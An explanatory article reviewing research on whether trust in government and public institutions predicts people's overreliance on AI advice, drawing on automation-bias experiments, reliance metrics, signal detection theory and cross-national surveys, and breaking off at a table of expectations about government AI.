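# Does trust in institutions predict overreliance on AI advice?

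## What institutional trust and overreliance mean

Institutional trust is a person's confidence in public bodies such as government, parliament, courts and the civil service. Overreliance on AI means following an AI system's advice when the advice is wrong. Most research on institutional trust comes from political scientists, who use surveys, while most research on overreliance comes from psychologists and computer scientists, who use experiments. Both fields bear on whether people who trust their institutions are also more likely to accept wrong advice from an AI system, especially when a public body runs it.

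Suppose Maria and Jonas receive the same housing benefit, and each takes on a few hours of paid work. Both think they have to report the earnings, but when they ask the chatbot on the benefit office's website, it wrongly replies that earnings this small need no report. Anyone who acts on that reply will owe money later. Maria trusts the government and the office, while Jonas trusts neither. If people carry their trust in a known body over to a new product associated with it, which is called trust transfer, we would expect Maria to give up her correct view and Jonas to keep his. But Maria may trust the office enough to phone and ask, and Jonas may prefer a machine to an official. To find out whether trust predicts overreliance, we have to measure their trust separately from what they do with the chatbot's answer.

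### Trust in public bodies, in people and in AI

The OECD's Survey on Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions (2026) defines trust as a belief that a person or institution will behave in the positive way one expects. It measures trust with one question, "how much do you trust the national government?", answered from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Answers from 0 to 4 count as low or no trust, 5 as neutral, and 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and on average across the members surveyed in 2025, 40% of people had high or moderately high trust and 43% had low or no trust.

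Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, offers no midpoint. For each institution, interviewers for the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026) asked: "do you tend to trust it or tend not to trust it?" Someone who would have picked 5 on the OECD's scale has to come down on one side or say "don't know". This may be part of the reason why the two surveys can give different pictures of one country. In spring 2026, 59% of Danes told Eurobarometer that they tend to trust their government, yet Denmark is not among the eight countries where the OECD found a majority answering 6 or higher. (The OECD asked about half a year earlier, and a Danish general election fell in the middle of the Eurobarometer fieldwork, so wording need not be the whole explanation.)

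Answers to such questions also change quickly. The European Commission found that the share of Dutch people who tend to trust their government rose by 25 percentage points, to 49%, in the six months after the October 2025 general election. It seems unlikely that so many people's character changed so quickly. The question partly measures opinion of whoever is in office, so a researcher who wants to know how someone will treat a benefit office's chatbot may learn more by asking about the civil service. The OECD found that people trust the civil service and local government more than national government, and trust the police, courts and armed forces most.

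The *Trust* page of Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, distinguishes social trust, which is trust between individuals, from confidence in organisations. A person can trust their neighbours but distrust parliament. Eurofound also uses a broader definition of institutions than the one used for Maria and Jonas, since it includes the media, churches and corporations. If a question about trust in "institutions" includes companies, the answers may partly reflect what people think of the firms that build chatbots.

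Trust in AI is a person's stated willingness to depend on AI systems, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person then does with the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on how people choose among AI advisers, makes the usual distinction between trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. The two are related but often differ. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time or effort, and therefore treats overreliance as a behaviour and not as a feeling. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how experimenters measure trust and reliance, adds that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.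 Jonas is in that position at eleven at night, with a form due at midnight.

Researchers use "trust in AI" to mean different things, which makes their studies hard to compare. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, uses the phrase for reliance itself, under uncertainty and with limited control. The phrase can therefore mean a questionnaire score in one paper and a choice with money at stake in another, so it is safer to check what the researchers recorded than to rely on the label.

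### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking it, and to discount evidence against it. Mosier and colleagues published the formal definition in 1998, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, repeats it. The definition covers two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong instruction, as Maria would if she stopped reporting her earnings because the chatbot told her to. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the system failed to flag it, as Maria would if she missed a deadline that the chatbot never mentioned.

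Linda Skitka, a psychologist, ran the classic experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in the late 1990s (*Blindly Following the Computer*, Aviation Today, 2000). According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students worked through simulated flights containing 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right. On six events the aid stayed silent, and those with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

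In the same experiment, students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it, so relying on it was generally reasonable. Afterwards, they estimated that its instructions were about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%. On a questionnaire, they would have seemed mildly sceptical of the aid, yet they followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be correct.

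Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people give advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, often after seeing it err. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its five studies, participants chose whether to stake a cash bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. One task was to predict how well business students had done on their course. The model forecast better than the humans in every study, but participants who had seen it forecast, and therefore make mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not. This was mostly true even of those who had seen it beat the human. Choosing the human's forecasts cost participants money, and it is an example of underreliance, which means rejecting AI advice when it is right.

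Algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to the same advice when it is said to come from an algorithm and not a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them a second estimate of 163 pounds, and let them revise. Some participants read that the estimate came from an algorithm, others that it came from other people. The researchers then computed the weight on advice:

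$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The average was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to a person. Someone whose first estimate was 143 pounds would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect and the people who moved furthest towards it did best. An experiment like this can show a preference for algorithms but not overreliance.

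Aversion and appreciation are compatible findings, though people often cite them as opposites. Logg and colleagues note that in the 2015 studies, participants who had not yet seen the model at work chose it more often than they chose the human. Irlenbusch likewise treats the two as patterns that depend on context rather than as personal traits. All three founding studies are now dated. Their machines were a cockpit alarm, a statistical formula and an average of other people's guesses, none of which could hold a conversation or defend a wrong answer in fluent prose.

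### Measuring overreliance

The standard method for measuring reliance comes from research on human advice. A person answers a question, sees the advice, and gives a final answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes the first answer is available, because a researcher needs it to compare the final decision with what the person would have achieved alone and with the best possible combination of human and machine. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

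Many experimenters report simpler measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people who overestimate their own competence, gives the usual formulas. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's advice. Neither formula takes into account whether the advice was right.

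A hypothetical example shows how much this hides. Maria and Jonas each ask a chatbot 100 questions, and it answers 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly.

| | Advice right, followed | Advice right, rejected (underreliance) | Advice wrong, followed (overreliance) | Advice wrong, rejected | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| Jonas | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80% |

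Maria and Jonas both agree with the chatbot 80% of the time. Maria follows 4 of the 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 20%, while Jonas follows 16, a rate of 80%. He also rejects four times as many correct answers as she does. They are equally ready to accept advice but differ in how well they tell correct answers from wrong ones, a distinction that signal detection theory formalizes.

Calibration is the match between how far people rely on a system and how often it is right. In the example, both people accept 80% of the advice from a system that is right 80% of the time. On those totals alone, both look perfectly calibrated, but Jonas clearly is not. Irlenbusch makes the general point that nobody can infer calibration from use or acceptance alone.

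Jonas's first answers help show how far the advice was to blame for the 16 wrong answers he followed. Suppose that on 10 of the 20 questions the chatbot got wrong, he had already given the same wrong answer before he saw the advice. On those, the chatbot at worst failed to correct him. On the other 10 he started out right, and he gave up his right answer on 6 of them. According to Raees and Papangelis, an older approach counts all 16 as overreliance, while a newer one, dating from 2023, leaves out the cases where person and machine made the same mistake. The newer approach measures relative self-reliance, which is how often people who started out right kept their answer when the advice was wrong. Jonas did so in 4 out of 10 cases. The remaining 6 out of 10 is the purest measure of overreliance available, because in those cases the advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

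The method may understate overreliance among people who open a chatbot with no view at all, because having to answer first slows the acceptance of advice. Techniques that force people to think are among the few that tend to improve reliance, according to Raees and Papangelis. The method is also hard to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a conversation has no single point at which the user accepts or rejects advice, and that a long reply can be partly right. Much of the evidence on language models therefore comes from narrow tasks, such as judging whether a factual statement is true.

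### What it would take to show that trust predicts overreliance

Institutional trust predicts overreliance if people with higher trust scores later follow wrong advice more often. A study can show this only if the researchers measure trust before participants use the AI system. Someone who has just been misled by a government chatbot may trust the government less, so a trust score taken then would partly reflect the effect of the advice. This timing problem is common. For instance, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in a model only after the participants had chosen whether to bet on it.

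The researchers must then observe behaviour. Asking people whether they would follow an official chatbot only measures another attitude, and Skitka's students showed how far attitudes and actions can diverge. Some of the advice must be wrong, because if it is all correct, the most trusting participants will score best and following the advice will be good judgement. Some must also be correct, so that the researchers can tell whether trusting people are especially prone to accepting errors or accept more advice of any kind.

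Many studies meet only one or two of these conditions. Large surveys collect thousands of people's views on government, and sometimes on AI, but don't observe them taking advice. In laboratory experiments, researchers plant wrong answers and count who follows them, but they usually ask participants about trust in the system they are using. Studies that measure behaviour are also less common than the size of the field suggests. Raees and Papangelis started with 729 search results and kept 22 papers, excluding, among others, those that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching.

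A study that met every condition would still show only that trust predicts overreliance, not that it causes overreliance. Maria may differ from Jonas in age, schooling, income or experience of being let down by an office, and any of these could shape both her trust and her habit of checking. Separating the effect of trust from these other influences requires statistical controls or an experiment that changes some aspect of trust, for instance by labeling the advice as a ministry's for some participants and a company's for others.

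## Why trust in institutions might, or might not, carry over to AI advice

Theorists disagree about whether trust in institutions makes people more or less likely to rely on AI. One person may believe a benefit office's chatbot because she trusts the office, while another may believe it because he trusts machines more than officials. Research on trust between strangers suggests that trusting people are harder to fool than suspicious ones. People's opinion of their parliament may also have very little to do with their opinion of a chatbot.

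### Trust transfer

The theory of trust transfer comes from the early years of online shopping, when customers had to decide whether to buy from shops they had never heard of. Stewart and Zhang (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, use the term for initial trust in an unknown person or organisation. Stewart, in *Transference as a Means of Building Trust in World Wide Web Sites*, derived the idea from cognitive balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider published in 1958. Heider thought people are uncomfortable holding clashing attitudes towards things they see as belonging together.

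Maria trusts the benefit office, and because she finds the chatbot on the office's website, under its logo, she assumes the two belong together. According to the theory, doubting the chatbot would then conflict with trusting the office, and the easiest way to avoid the conflict is to trust the chatbot too. So she checks its answer less carefully than she would check a stranger's. Her trust transfers only if she doesn't avoid the conflict in another way, either by deciding that the chatbot is a contractor's product and not really the office's, or by thinking less of the office.

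*Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (Stewart, 2003) reports that a picture of a building on a shop's website, which hinted at a physical store, made people more willing to say they would buy from it, although such a picture is poor evidence about the goods. According to Stewart, trust passes across a link between two organisations when people see them as similar and as interacting with each other. *Effects of Web-Based Groupings on Trust Transfer* (Stewart and Malaga, 2003) lists the beliefs that can transfer: that the other party is honest, competent, benevolent and reliable. Competence and reliability matter most for a chatbot, but they are also the beliefs that a logo least obviously supports.

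People might nonetheless rely on an institution's logo because, as Irlenbusch points out, those affected by an algorithm rarely see its training data or how anyone validated it, so they infer its quality from the organisation that uses it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites research in which trust in local government and political leaders carried over to government systems that use AI.

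In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) offer a more demanding test by comparing a system that Chinese institutions regulate with one that they don't. They surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had used both a domestic AI product, such as DeepSeek, and a foreign one, such as ChatGPT. Participants with low institutional trust rated the competence and reliability of the two systems about equally, at 3.36 for DeepSeek and 3.38 for ChatGPT on a five-point scale. Those with high institutional trust gave DeepSeek 3.81 and ChatGPT 3.62. The wider gap among high-trust participants fits trust transfer. But ChatGPT's score was also higher in that group, by about half as much as DeepSeek's, and this needs another explanation because the Chinese state does not vouch for ChatGPT. Perhaps some people are more trusting in general, or more inclined to agree with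 statements in a questionnaire.

If trust transfer is the main mechanism, people with more institutional trust should accept more AI advice, whether it is right or wrong. The link should be strongest when a public body visibly backs the system, and trust in that particular body should matter more than trust in parliament. The link should also weaken with use, because the theory concerns *initial* trust in something unknown, and after fifty answers Maria can judge the chatbot by its own record.

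### Discernment

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi spent much of his career arguing that trust is not gullibility. In *Trust and Social Intelligence* (Yamagishi, 2011), he describes asking hundreds of Japanese students about two proverbs. One advises people to regard everyone as a thief, and the other promises that you will never meet a devil as you walk through the social world. Two thirds of the students thought that believers in the thief proverb were smarter, but Yamagishi thought the opposite.

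He argues that dealing with strangers is both risky and instructive. People who trust others do it more often, are sometimes cheated, and learn to recognize cheats. People who distrust everyone avoid strangers, so they aren't cheated but learn nothing. When they do have to deal with a stranger, they judge badly and often lose, which confirms their distrust. Being good at spotting cheats also makes people more trusting, because they can trust strangers at less risk.

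This theory is about social trust (Yamagishi calls it general trust), not trust in government. The early experiments supported it. Kosugi and Yamagishi (1998), in *General trust and judgments of trustworthiness*, gave people stories about someone choosing between an honest and a dishonest act, and asked how likely the honest act was. With no further information, trusting participants gave higher estimates than distrustful ones, but they lowered their estimates more after reading something unfavourable about the character. Kikuchi, Watanabe and Yamagishi (1997), in *Judgment Accuracy of Other's Trustworthiness and General Trust*, found that trusting people also judged the trustworthiness of others more accurately.

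The best-known test outside Japan is Carter and Weber's *Not Pollyannas* (2010). Twenty-nine participants filled in a trust questionnaire and, some days later, watched eight videos of mock job interviews. Four of the candidates had been instructed to tell at least three significant lies, and every candidate earned an extra $20 if the interviewer believed them. Participants' trust scores accounted for 24% of the variation in how well they told liars from truth-tellers. Trusting participants caught more liars (a correlation of 0.54) but were not significantly better at recognising honest candidates (0.12). Carter and Weber had also asked 46 business students to choose between a trusting and a distrustful manager to conduct such interviews, and 39 chose the distrustful one.

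Twenty-nine people and eight videos is a very small study, and the result has not held up. In an online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Not Pollyannas* entry lists a single attempt to repeat it, and that attempt failed. In Levine, Markowitz and colleagues (2024), in *A Registered Conceptual Replication and Extension of Carter and Weber (2010)*, trust did not predict how accurately people detected deception. (Accounts differ on whether it predicted truth bias, the tendency to believe people whether or not they are lying. The summary in FORRT's entry reports no link, while *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025), a later study of trust and belief, describes the same replication as having found one.)

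Other results support Yamagishi's theory only weakly, or point the other way. Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between the Level of General Trust and the Judgment Accuracy*, had 107 Japanese students decide how much of 500 yen to give to their group, then sit around a table and judge who had given at least half. They were right 55% of the time, and their accuracy correlated with trust at 0.22. But spotting those who gave little is the skill that protects people from exploitation, and its raw correlation with trust was −0.04. This rose to 0.22 only after the researchers adjusted for personality, the share of generous people in each group and each student's tendency to call others generous. Manson, Gervais and Bryant (2018), in *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices*, showed 108 American students 90-second clips of strangers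 talking. More trusting students were less accurate about the strangers with more psychopathic traits, who are presumably the ones it is important to identify.

Hayashi and Yosano (2005), in *Trust as an adaptive strategy*, questioned the scale that Kosugi and Yamagishi had used and, with a different measure, found that distrustful people reacted strongly to favourable information and quickly became willing to trust. Trusting and distrustful people would then each respond most to news that contradicts their starting assumption. Trust may also be a proxy for something else, such as intelligence. *Generalized Trust and Intelligence in the United States* reports a strong correlation between the two, and one explanation it considers is that intelligent people are better judges of whom to trust.

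Even if Yamagishi was right about people, the skill may not help with chatbots. Carter and Weber's trusting participants reported paying more attention to fidgeting and tone of voice, which are real clues to lying. A chatbot's written answer offers neither, and it can be just as fluent when it is wrong.

The discernment account predicts that Maria will stop relying on the chatbot sooner than Jonas if it contradicts itself or cites a rule she knows is out of date. If a wrong answer looks exactly like a right one, she has only her starting assumption to go on, and Kosugi and Yamagishi found that this assumption is more favourable among trusting people. She would then overrely more than Jonas, despite being the better judge of character. Both predictions assume that people who trust institutions resemble people who trust strangers, which the experiments did not test.

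### Substitution

Distrust of officials could also push people towards AI. Suppose Jonas has a question about the earnings rule but thinks the benefit office staff are biased against people like him. He believes that a chatbot, unlike the official he would otherwise have to ask, has no prejudices and nothing to gain by refusing him, so he accepts its advice. Jonas has a reason to think the chatbot is impartial, but that isn't enough to justify accepting its advice, because an impartial system can still be wrong about the rule.

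*Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI, contrasts trust transfer with the possibility that distrust in humans increases trust in AI, which Molina and Sundar (2024) found can happen under some conditions. Irlenbusch describes the same mechanism in hiring. In one field experiment at a technology recruiter, telling applicants that an AI would evaluate them raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men. In another study, women were more likely to choose an algorithm as their evaluator when the alternative was a man. Irlenbusch suggests that such people may not think the algorithm especially fair, but distrust the human alternative.

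These applicants were deciding who would judge them, not whether to believe a factual claim, so the experiments support the first half of the mechanism (distrust of people makes a machine attractive) but leave the second half open. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that people in China who distrust domestic institutions might value ChatGPT because it is independent of those institutions. Their figures give this little support, since participants with low institutional trust rated ChatGPT lower than other participants did, and not meaningfully higher than DeepSeek.

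Substitution predicts that people with *less* institutional trust rely more on AI, and therefore follow more wrong advice. But this should happen only where the AI seems independent of the people they distrust. Jonas might ask a commercial chatbot about his benefits but refuse to use the benefits office's own chatbot because he sees it as no different from the officials. Survey questions about "AI" in general cannot separate these cases. *Conditional Values* acknowledges this problem in its data from the World Values Survey, which has no question about whether people want AI to replace any particular institution.

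### Separate judgements

In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed a model of trust that researchers still use widely. They argued that a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party rests on three beliefs about that party:

- **Ability:** it has the skills for the task at hand.
- **Benevolence:** it means well towards the person who is trusting it.
- **Integrity:** it keeps to principles which that person finds acceptable.

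Someone can score high on one and low on another. Maria may be sure that the benefit office means well and follows the law, but still suspect that it bought a bad chatbot. Jonas may think that the office is dishonest but that its chatbot probably quotes the rules correctly.

Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, apply the model to institutional trust and AI. They argue that people judge a parliament mainly on benevolence and integrity, while judging AI also requires a view of what the system can do and what the people who build and regulate it intend. Because these judgments rest on different grounds, they expect institutional trust to be "at best weakly related" to trust in AI. They expect institutional trust to be more closely linked to confidence in AI governance, meaning the belief that laws and safeguards for AI are adequate and that organisations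 use it responsibly.

This argument is strongest for parliament and a general-purpose chatbot. It is weaker for a benefit office and its own chatbot, where some transfer of trust would be reasonable because the office's competence and good intentions directly affect whether it tested the chatbot properly. If the judgements are separate, though, Maria's and Jonas's views of government should be almost no help in predicting which of them follows the wrong answer, and their beliefs about the chatbot's accuracy should help much more.

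### Trust as a threshold for accepting advice

"Trusting people rely more" and "trusting people judge better" are claims about different things, and signal detection theory gives a way to separate them. Imagine that each piece of advice leaves the user with an impression of how plausible it is. Right advice seems more plausible on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The user accepts any advice whose plausibility exceeds some threshold, written *c*. If *H* is the share of right advice that the user accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice, then

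$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where *z* converts a share into units of the standard normal distribution. A threshold of zero is neutral, and a negative one is lenient. In the earlier example of 100 questions, Jonas followed 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, which gives him a sensitivity of zero.

Here is an illustrative case, with invented users, in which trust changes the threshold and nothing else.

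| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-trust user | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| High-trust user | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |

The high-trust user overrelies more, accepting half of all wrong advice where the other accepts less than a third. Whether this makes for worse decisions depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose each question has two possible answers, so that rejecting wrong advice yields the right answer and rejecting right advice yields a wrong one. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the error rates are

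$$\text{low trust: } 0.31p + 0.31(1-p) = 0.31$$

$$\text{high trust: } 0.16p + 0.50(1-p) = 0.50 - 0.34p$$

The high-trust and low-trust users make equally many errors when *p*, the share of questions the AI gets right, is about 0.56. Above that, the high-trust user makes fewer. If the AI gets 80 questions out of 100 right, the low-trust user accepts about 6 wrong answers and rejects 25 right ones, for 31 errors. The high-trust user accepts 10 wrong answers and rejects 13 right ones, for 23 errors.

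This counts all errors equally, which is often unrealistic. Maria may waste an afternoon on the phone if she rejects good advice about her benefit, but she may end up in debt if she accepts bad advice. In the 80% case, the low-trust user does better overall once accepting a wrong answer is a little over three times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

A user who was better at telling right advice from wrong, with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral threshold, would accept 84% of right advice, the same share as the high-trust user above, but only 16% of wrong advice.

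The four accounts translate into this model as follows.

| Account | Threshold of high-trust users | Sensitivity of high-trust users | When a public body runs the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust transfer | Lower | Same | Link with trust gets stronger |
| Discernment | Lower if there are no clues | Higher if there are clues | Little change |
| Substitution | Higher | Same | Link with trust weakens or disappears |
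| Separate judgements | Same | Same | Little change, unless the grounds overlap |

Some evidence suggests that suspicion mainly raises people's threshold for believing what they are told. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* reports that making people suspicious consistently reduces their truth bias (their tendency to believe others), but has mixed effects on their accuracy. In some experiments, suspicious people caught more lies but also disbelieved more truths, as they would if they had only become stricter. But experimenters induced this suspicion on the spot, and lasting differences between people may not have the same effect. In the three studies in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, 679 people rated their trust in others and later judged ambiguous statements, such as that drinking alcohol lowers core body temperature. More trusting people did not judge more of the statements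 true, whether the statements had no source, seemed to come from other participants, or were witness statements in a mock court case.

### How weak a link to expect

Suppose institutional trust does affect reliance, but only by first raising trust in AI. Each step is imperfect, so the effect gets diluted. If institutional trust has a correlation of 0.3 with trust in AI, trust in AI has a correlation of 0.3 with reliance, and there is no other path between them, then the expected correlation between institutional trust and reliance is

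$$0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$$

Institutional trust would then account for less than 1% of the variation in reliance. Suppose half of all users trust their institutions and half of all users accept a certain piece of advice. With a correlation of 0.09, about 54.5% of the trusting half would accept it, compared with 45.5% of the other half. This nine-point gap would matter across a service with millions of users, but it is very easy to miss in a laboratory.

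Both of the 0.3s are assumptions and may be too high. Huang and colleagues found that institutional trust correlated at 0.28 with the rated competence and reliability of AI and at 0.22 with emotional trust in it. But their institutional trust questionnaire asked specifically about the government's handling of AI, so trust in parliament or the courts might well correlate less strongly. On the second step, Yamagishi, Akutsu and colleagues note in *Two-Component model of general trust* that questionnaires about trust in other people often fail to predict trusting behaviour in the laboratory. Questionnaires about AI could have the same weakness.

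The usual standard for a study is an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. For a correlation of 0.09, the standard approximation gives a sample of

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.842}{\operatorname{artanh}(0.09)}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 967$$

Eighty-five people would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 with 80% power. A study with 250 participants would have only about a 29% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.09, so a null result from a sample of that size is little evidence against a weak link. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* gives 250 people as enough to detect a correlation of 0.10 with 80% power, but the same formula gives 783.

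Overreliance is even harder to study than reliance in general, because participants stop believing the system if it gives too many wrong answers. An experiment can therefore include only a few per person, which makes each person's score noisy. If half of the variation in scores were noise (a reliability of 0.5), the expected correlation would fall from 0.09 to about 0.06, and the study would need roughly 1,900 people.

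The assumption that there is no other path may also be false. Maria might follow an official chatbot because she is in the habit of following instructions in official letters, whatever she thinks of AI. If that habit added a direct effect of 0.10, the total effect would be 0.19, and 215 people would be enough. Substitution would make the direct effect negative, and at −0.09 it would cancel the indirect effect. A correlation near zero could therefore mean there is no link or two opposing links cancel out. Comparing an official system with an independent one would help distinguish these possibilities, since substitution should be weaker for the official one.

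## What surveys show between countries and between individuals

Trust transfer predicts that people who trust their institutions will also trust AI more. Surveys can test this prediction, but they cannot show what people do with AI advice. On average, trust in AI is no higher in countries where people trust the state. Within a country, however, people who trust their government are more hopeful about AI, at least when the government is the one using it.

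### Denmark and Romania

Danes trust their state far more than Romanians trust theirs, so trust transfer predicts that Danes should also trust AI more. In October 2026, Lucau and colleagues checked that prediction. They took data on institutional trust from the spring 2026 Eurobarometer and data on trust in AI from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne that the accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped to fund.

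| | Denmark | Romania | Danish lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tend to trust the national government | 59% | 31% | 28 points |
| Tend to trust parliament | 67% | 25% | 42 points |
| Tend to trust the legal system | 90% | 45% | 45 points |
| Trust in AI (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 4.1 | −0.3 |
| Willing to trust AI | 41% | 45% | −4 points |
| Say AI laws and safeguards are adequate | 36% | 47% | −11 points |

The Danish lead on trust in institutions is stable. In each of four Eurobarometer waves since spring 2023, Danes led on trust in government by 25 to 33 points. If much of that trust carried over to AI, they should have led on AI too, but they were slightly behind.

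The Romanian lead on AI may not be real, though. The Melbourne survey used online panels of about 1,000 people per country, and 56% of the Romanian panel had a degree, compared with 45% of the Danish one. Graduates trust AI more than other people do, but this difference in education probably matters little on its own. Even if graduates were 20 percentage points more likely to be willing to trust AI, the Romanian result would fall only about two points, from 45% to 43%, if Romania's panel had the same share of graduates as Denmark's.

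A more serious problem is that the Melbourne survey's Romanian panel probably contains too many keen AI users. In 2025, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 48% of Danes and 18% of Romanians had used generative AI in the previous three months. In the Melbourne survey, 57% of Danes and 62% of Romanians said they used AI at least every few months. The Melbourne question covers more kinds of AI and a longer period, but that seems unlikely to explain why Romania is 30 points behind Denmark in one survey and 5 points ahead in the other. Across the whole Melbourne survey, people who used AI more often also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.48), so such a panel would overstate Romanians' trust in AI.

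Danes were more positive than Romanians on some other questions. In a 2024 Eurobarometer that Lucau and colleagues cite, 86% of Danes and 55% of Romanians took a positive view of robots and AI at work. The Melbourne researchers also asked how much confidence people had in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. Lucau and colleagues, reading from a chart, estimate that roughly 71% of Danes and 43% of Romanians had at least moderate confidence. So Danes' trust in the state may well extend to the state's own AI but not to AI in general.

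Comparing two countries cannot settle whether trust in institutions and trust in AI are linked. Denmark and Romania also differ in income, schooling and digital skills, and any of these could hide a real link. The three authors, who all work at GuidingAI in Denmark, call their comparison descriptive and test no statistical association. The comparison is still good evidence against a link so strong that a country's trust in its institutions would largely determine its trust in AI.

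### Trust in AI across 47 countries

The full Melbourne survey covers more countries. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025. They measured trust in AI with seven questions, such as how willing people were to rely on information from an AI system or to share personal information with one. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Nigeria (5.3), India (5.2) and China (5.0) scored highest on the seven-point scale.

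Finland had the lowest score of all 47 countries, at 3.2, while neighboring Norway had the highest of any advanced economy, at 4.4. If institutional trust drove these scores, we would not expect two Nordic democracies to differ this much.

The gap between emerging and advanced economies partly reflects who joins online panels. Gillespie and colleagues report that people who answer online surveys in emerging economies tend to be younger, richer, more urban and better educated than the general population. In the Indian sample, 87% had a university degree. The differences between countries remained when the researchers adjusted for age and education, but this check did not adjust for income. They found that people with high incomes were about twice as likely to trust AI as people with low incomes.

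Politics may explain another part of the gap. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), a working paper, compared the Melbourne scores with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. People in less democratic countries were, on average, more accepting of AI, thought it more trustworthy and trusted it more. Taking the democracy score into account cut the lead of emerging economies by 35 to 40%. The pattern held without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom.

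The evidence is weaker for trust in AI, the outcome that matters most here, than for the other two outcomes. Before adjustment, a country five points lower on the democracy index scored about 0.9 higher on trust in AI. Adjusting for age, sex, education, national income and AI literacy shrank the difference to about 0.2, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 47 countries. The adjustment may also remove too much of the difference, because the AI literacy measures come mostly from people's ratings of their own knowledge and skill, and people enthusiastic about AI may rate both the technology and themselves highly.

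A democracy index also differs from institutional trust, because it rates how a country's institutions work, and citizens may think better or worse of them than the rating suggests. Gillespie and colleagues name six countries where most people have at least moderate confidence in the government's use of AI: Norway, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and China. Trust in AI averages 4.7 in these countries and 3.9 in the 13 countries where at least half the population lacks that confidence. So low democracy scores and high trust in AI could fit trust transfer quite well, if people in undemocratic countries have (or at least report) a lot of confidence in the state.

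Kiss and Rosa-García suggest similar explanations. People who live with opaque official decisions may get used to them and stop asking for reasons, which would make an opaque AI system easier to accept. They may also have learned to defer to authority, or they may defend the institutions they live under and extend the same tolerance to machines. Kiss and Rosa-García don't test these explanations, but they cite a study by Pham and colleagues of 4,004 people in eight European countries that came closer to doing so. People in flawed democracies reported more trust in government bodies and a more positive attitude to AI overall than people in full democracies, but no more trust in specific AI solutions.

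### Six expectations of government AI

The most useful source on individuals is *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026), which reports part of the OECD's 2025 trust survey. The OECD asked people to think about how government agencies could use AI in the future and to rate, from 0 to 10, how confident they were that the agencies would achieve six outcomes. Answers from 6 to 10 counted as confident.

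| Outcome of government AI | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final decisions in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about where and how agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

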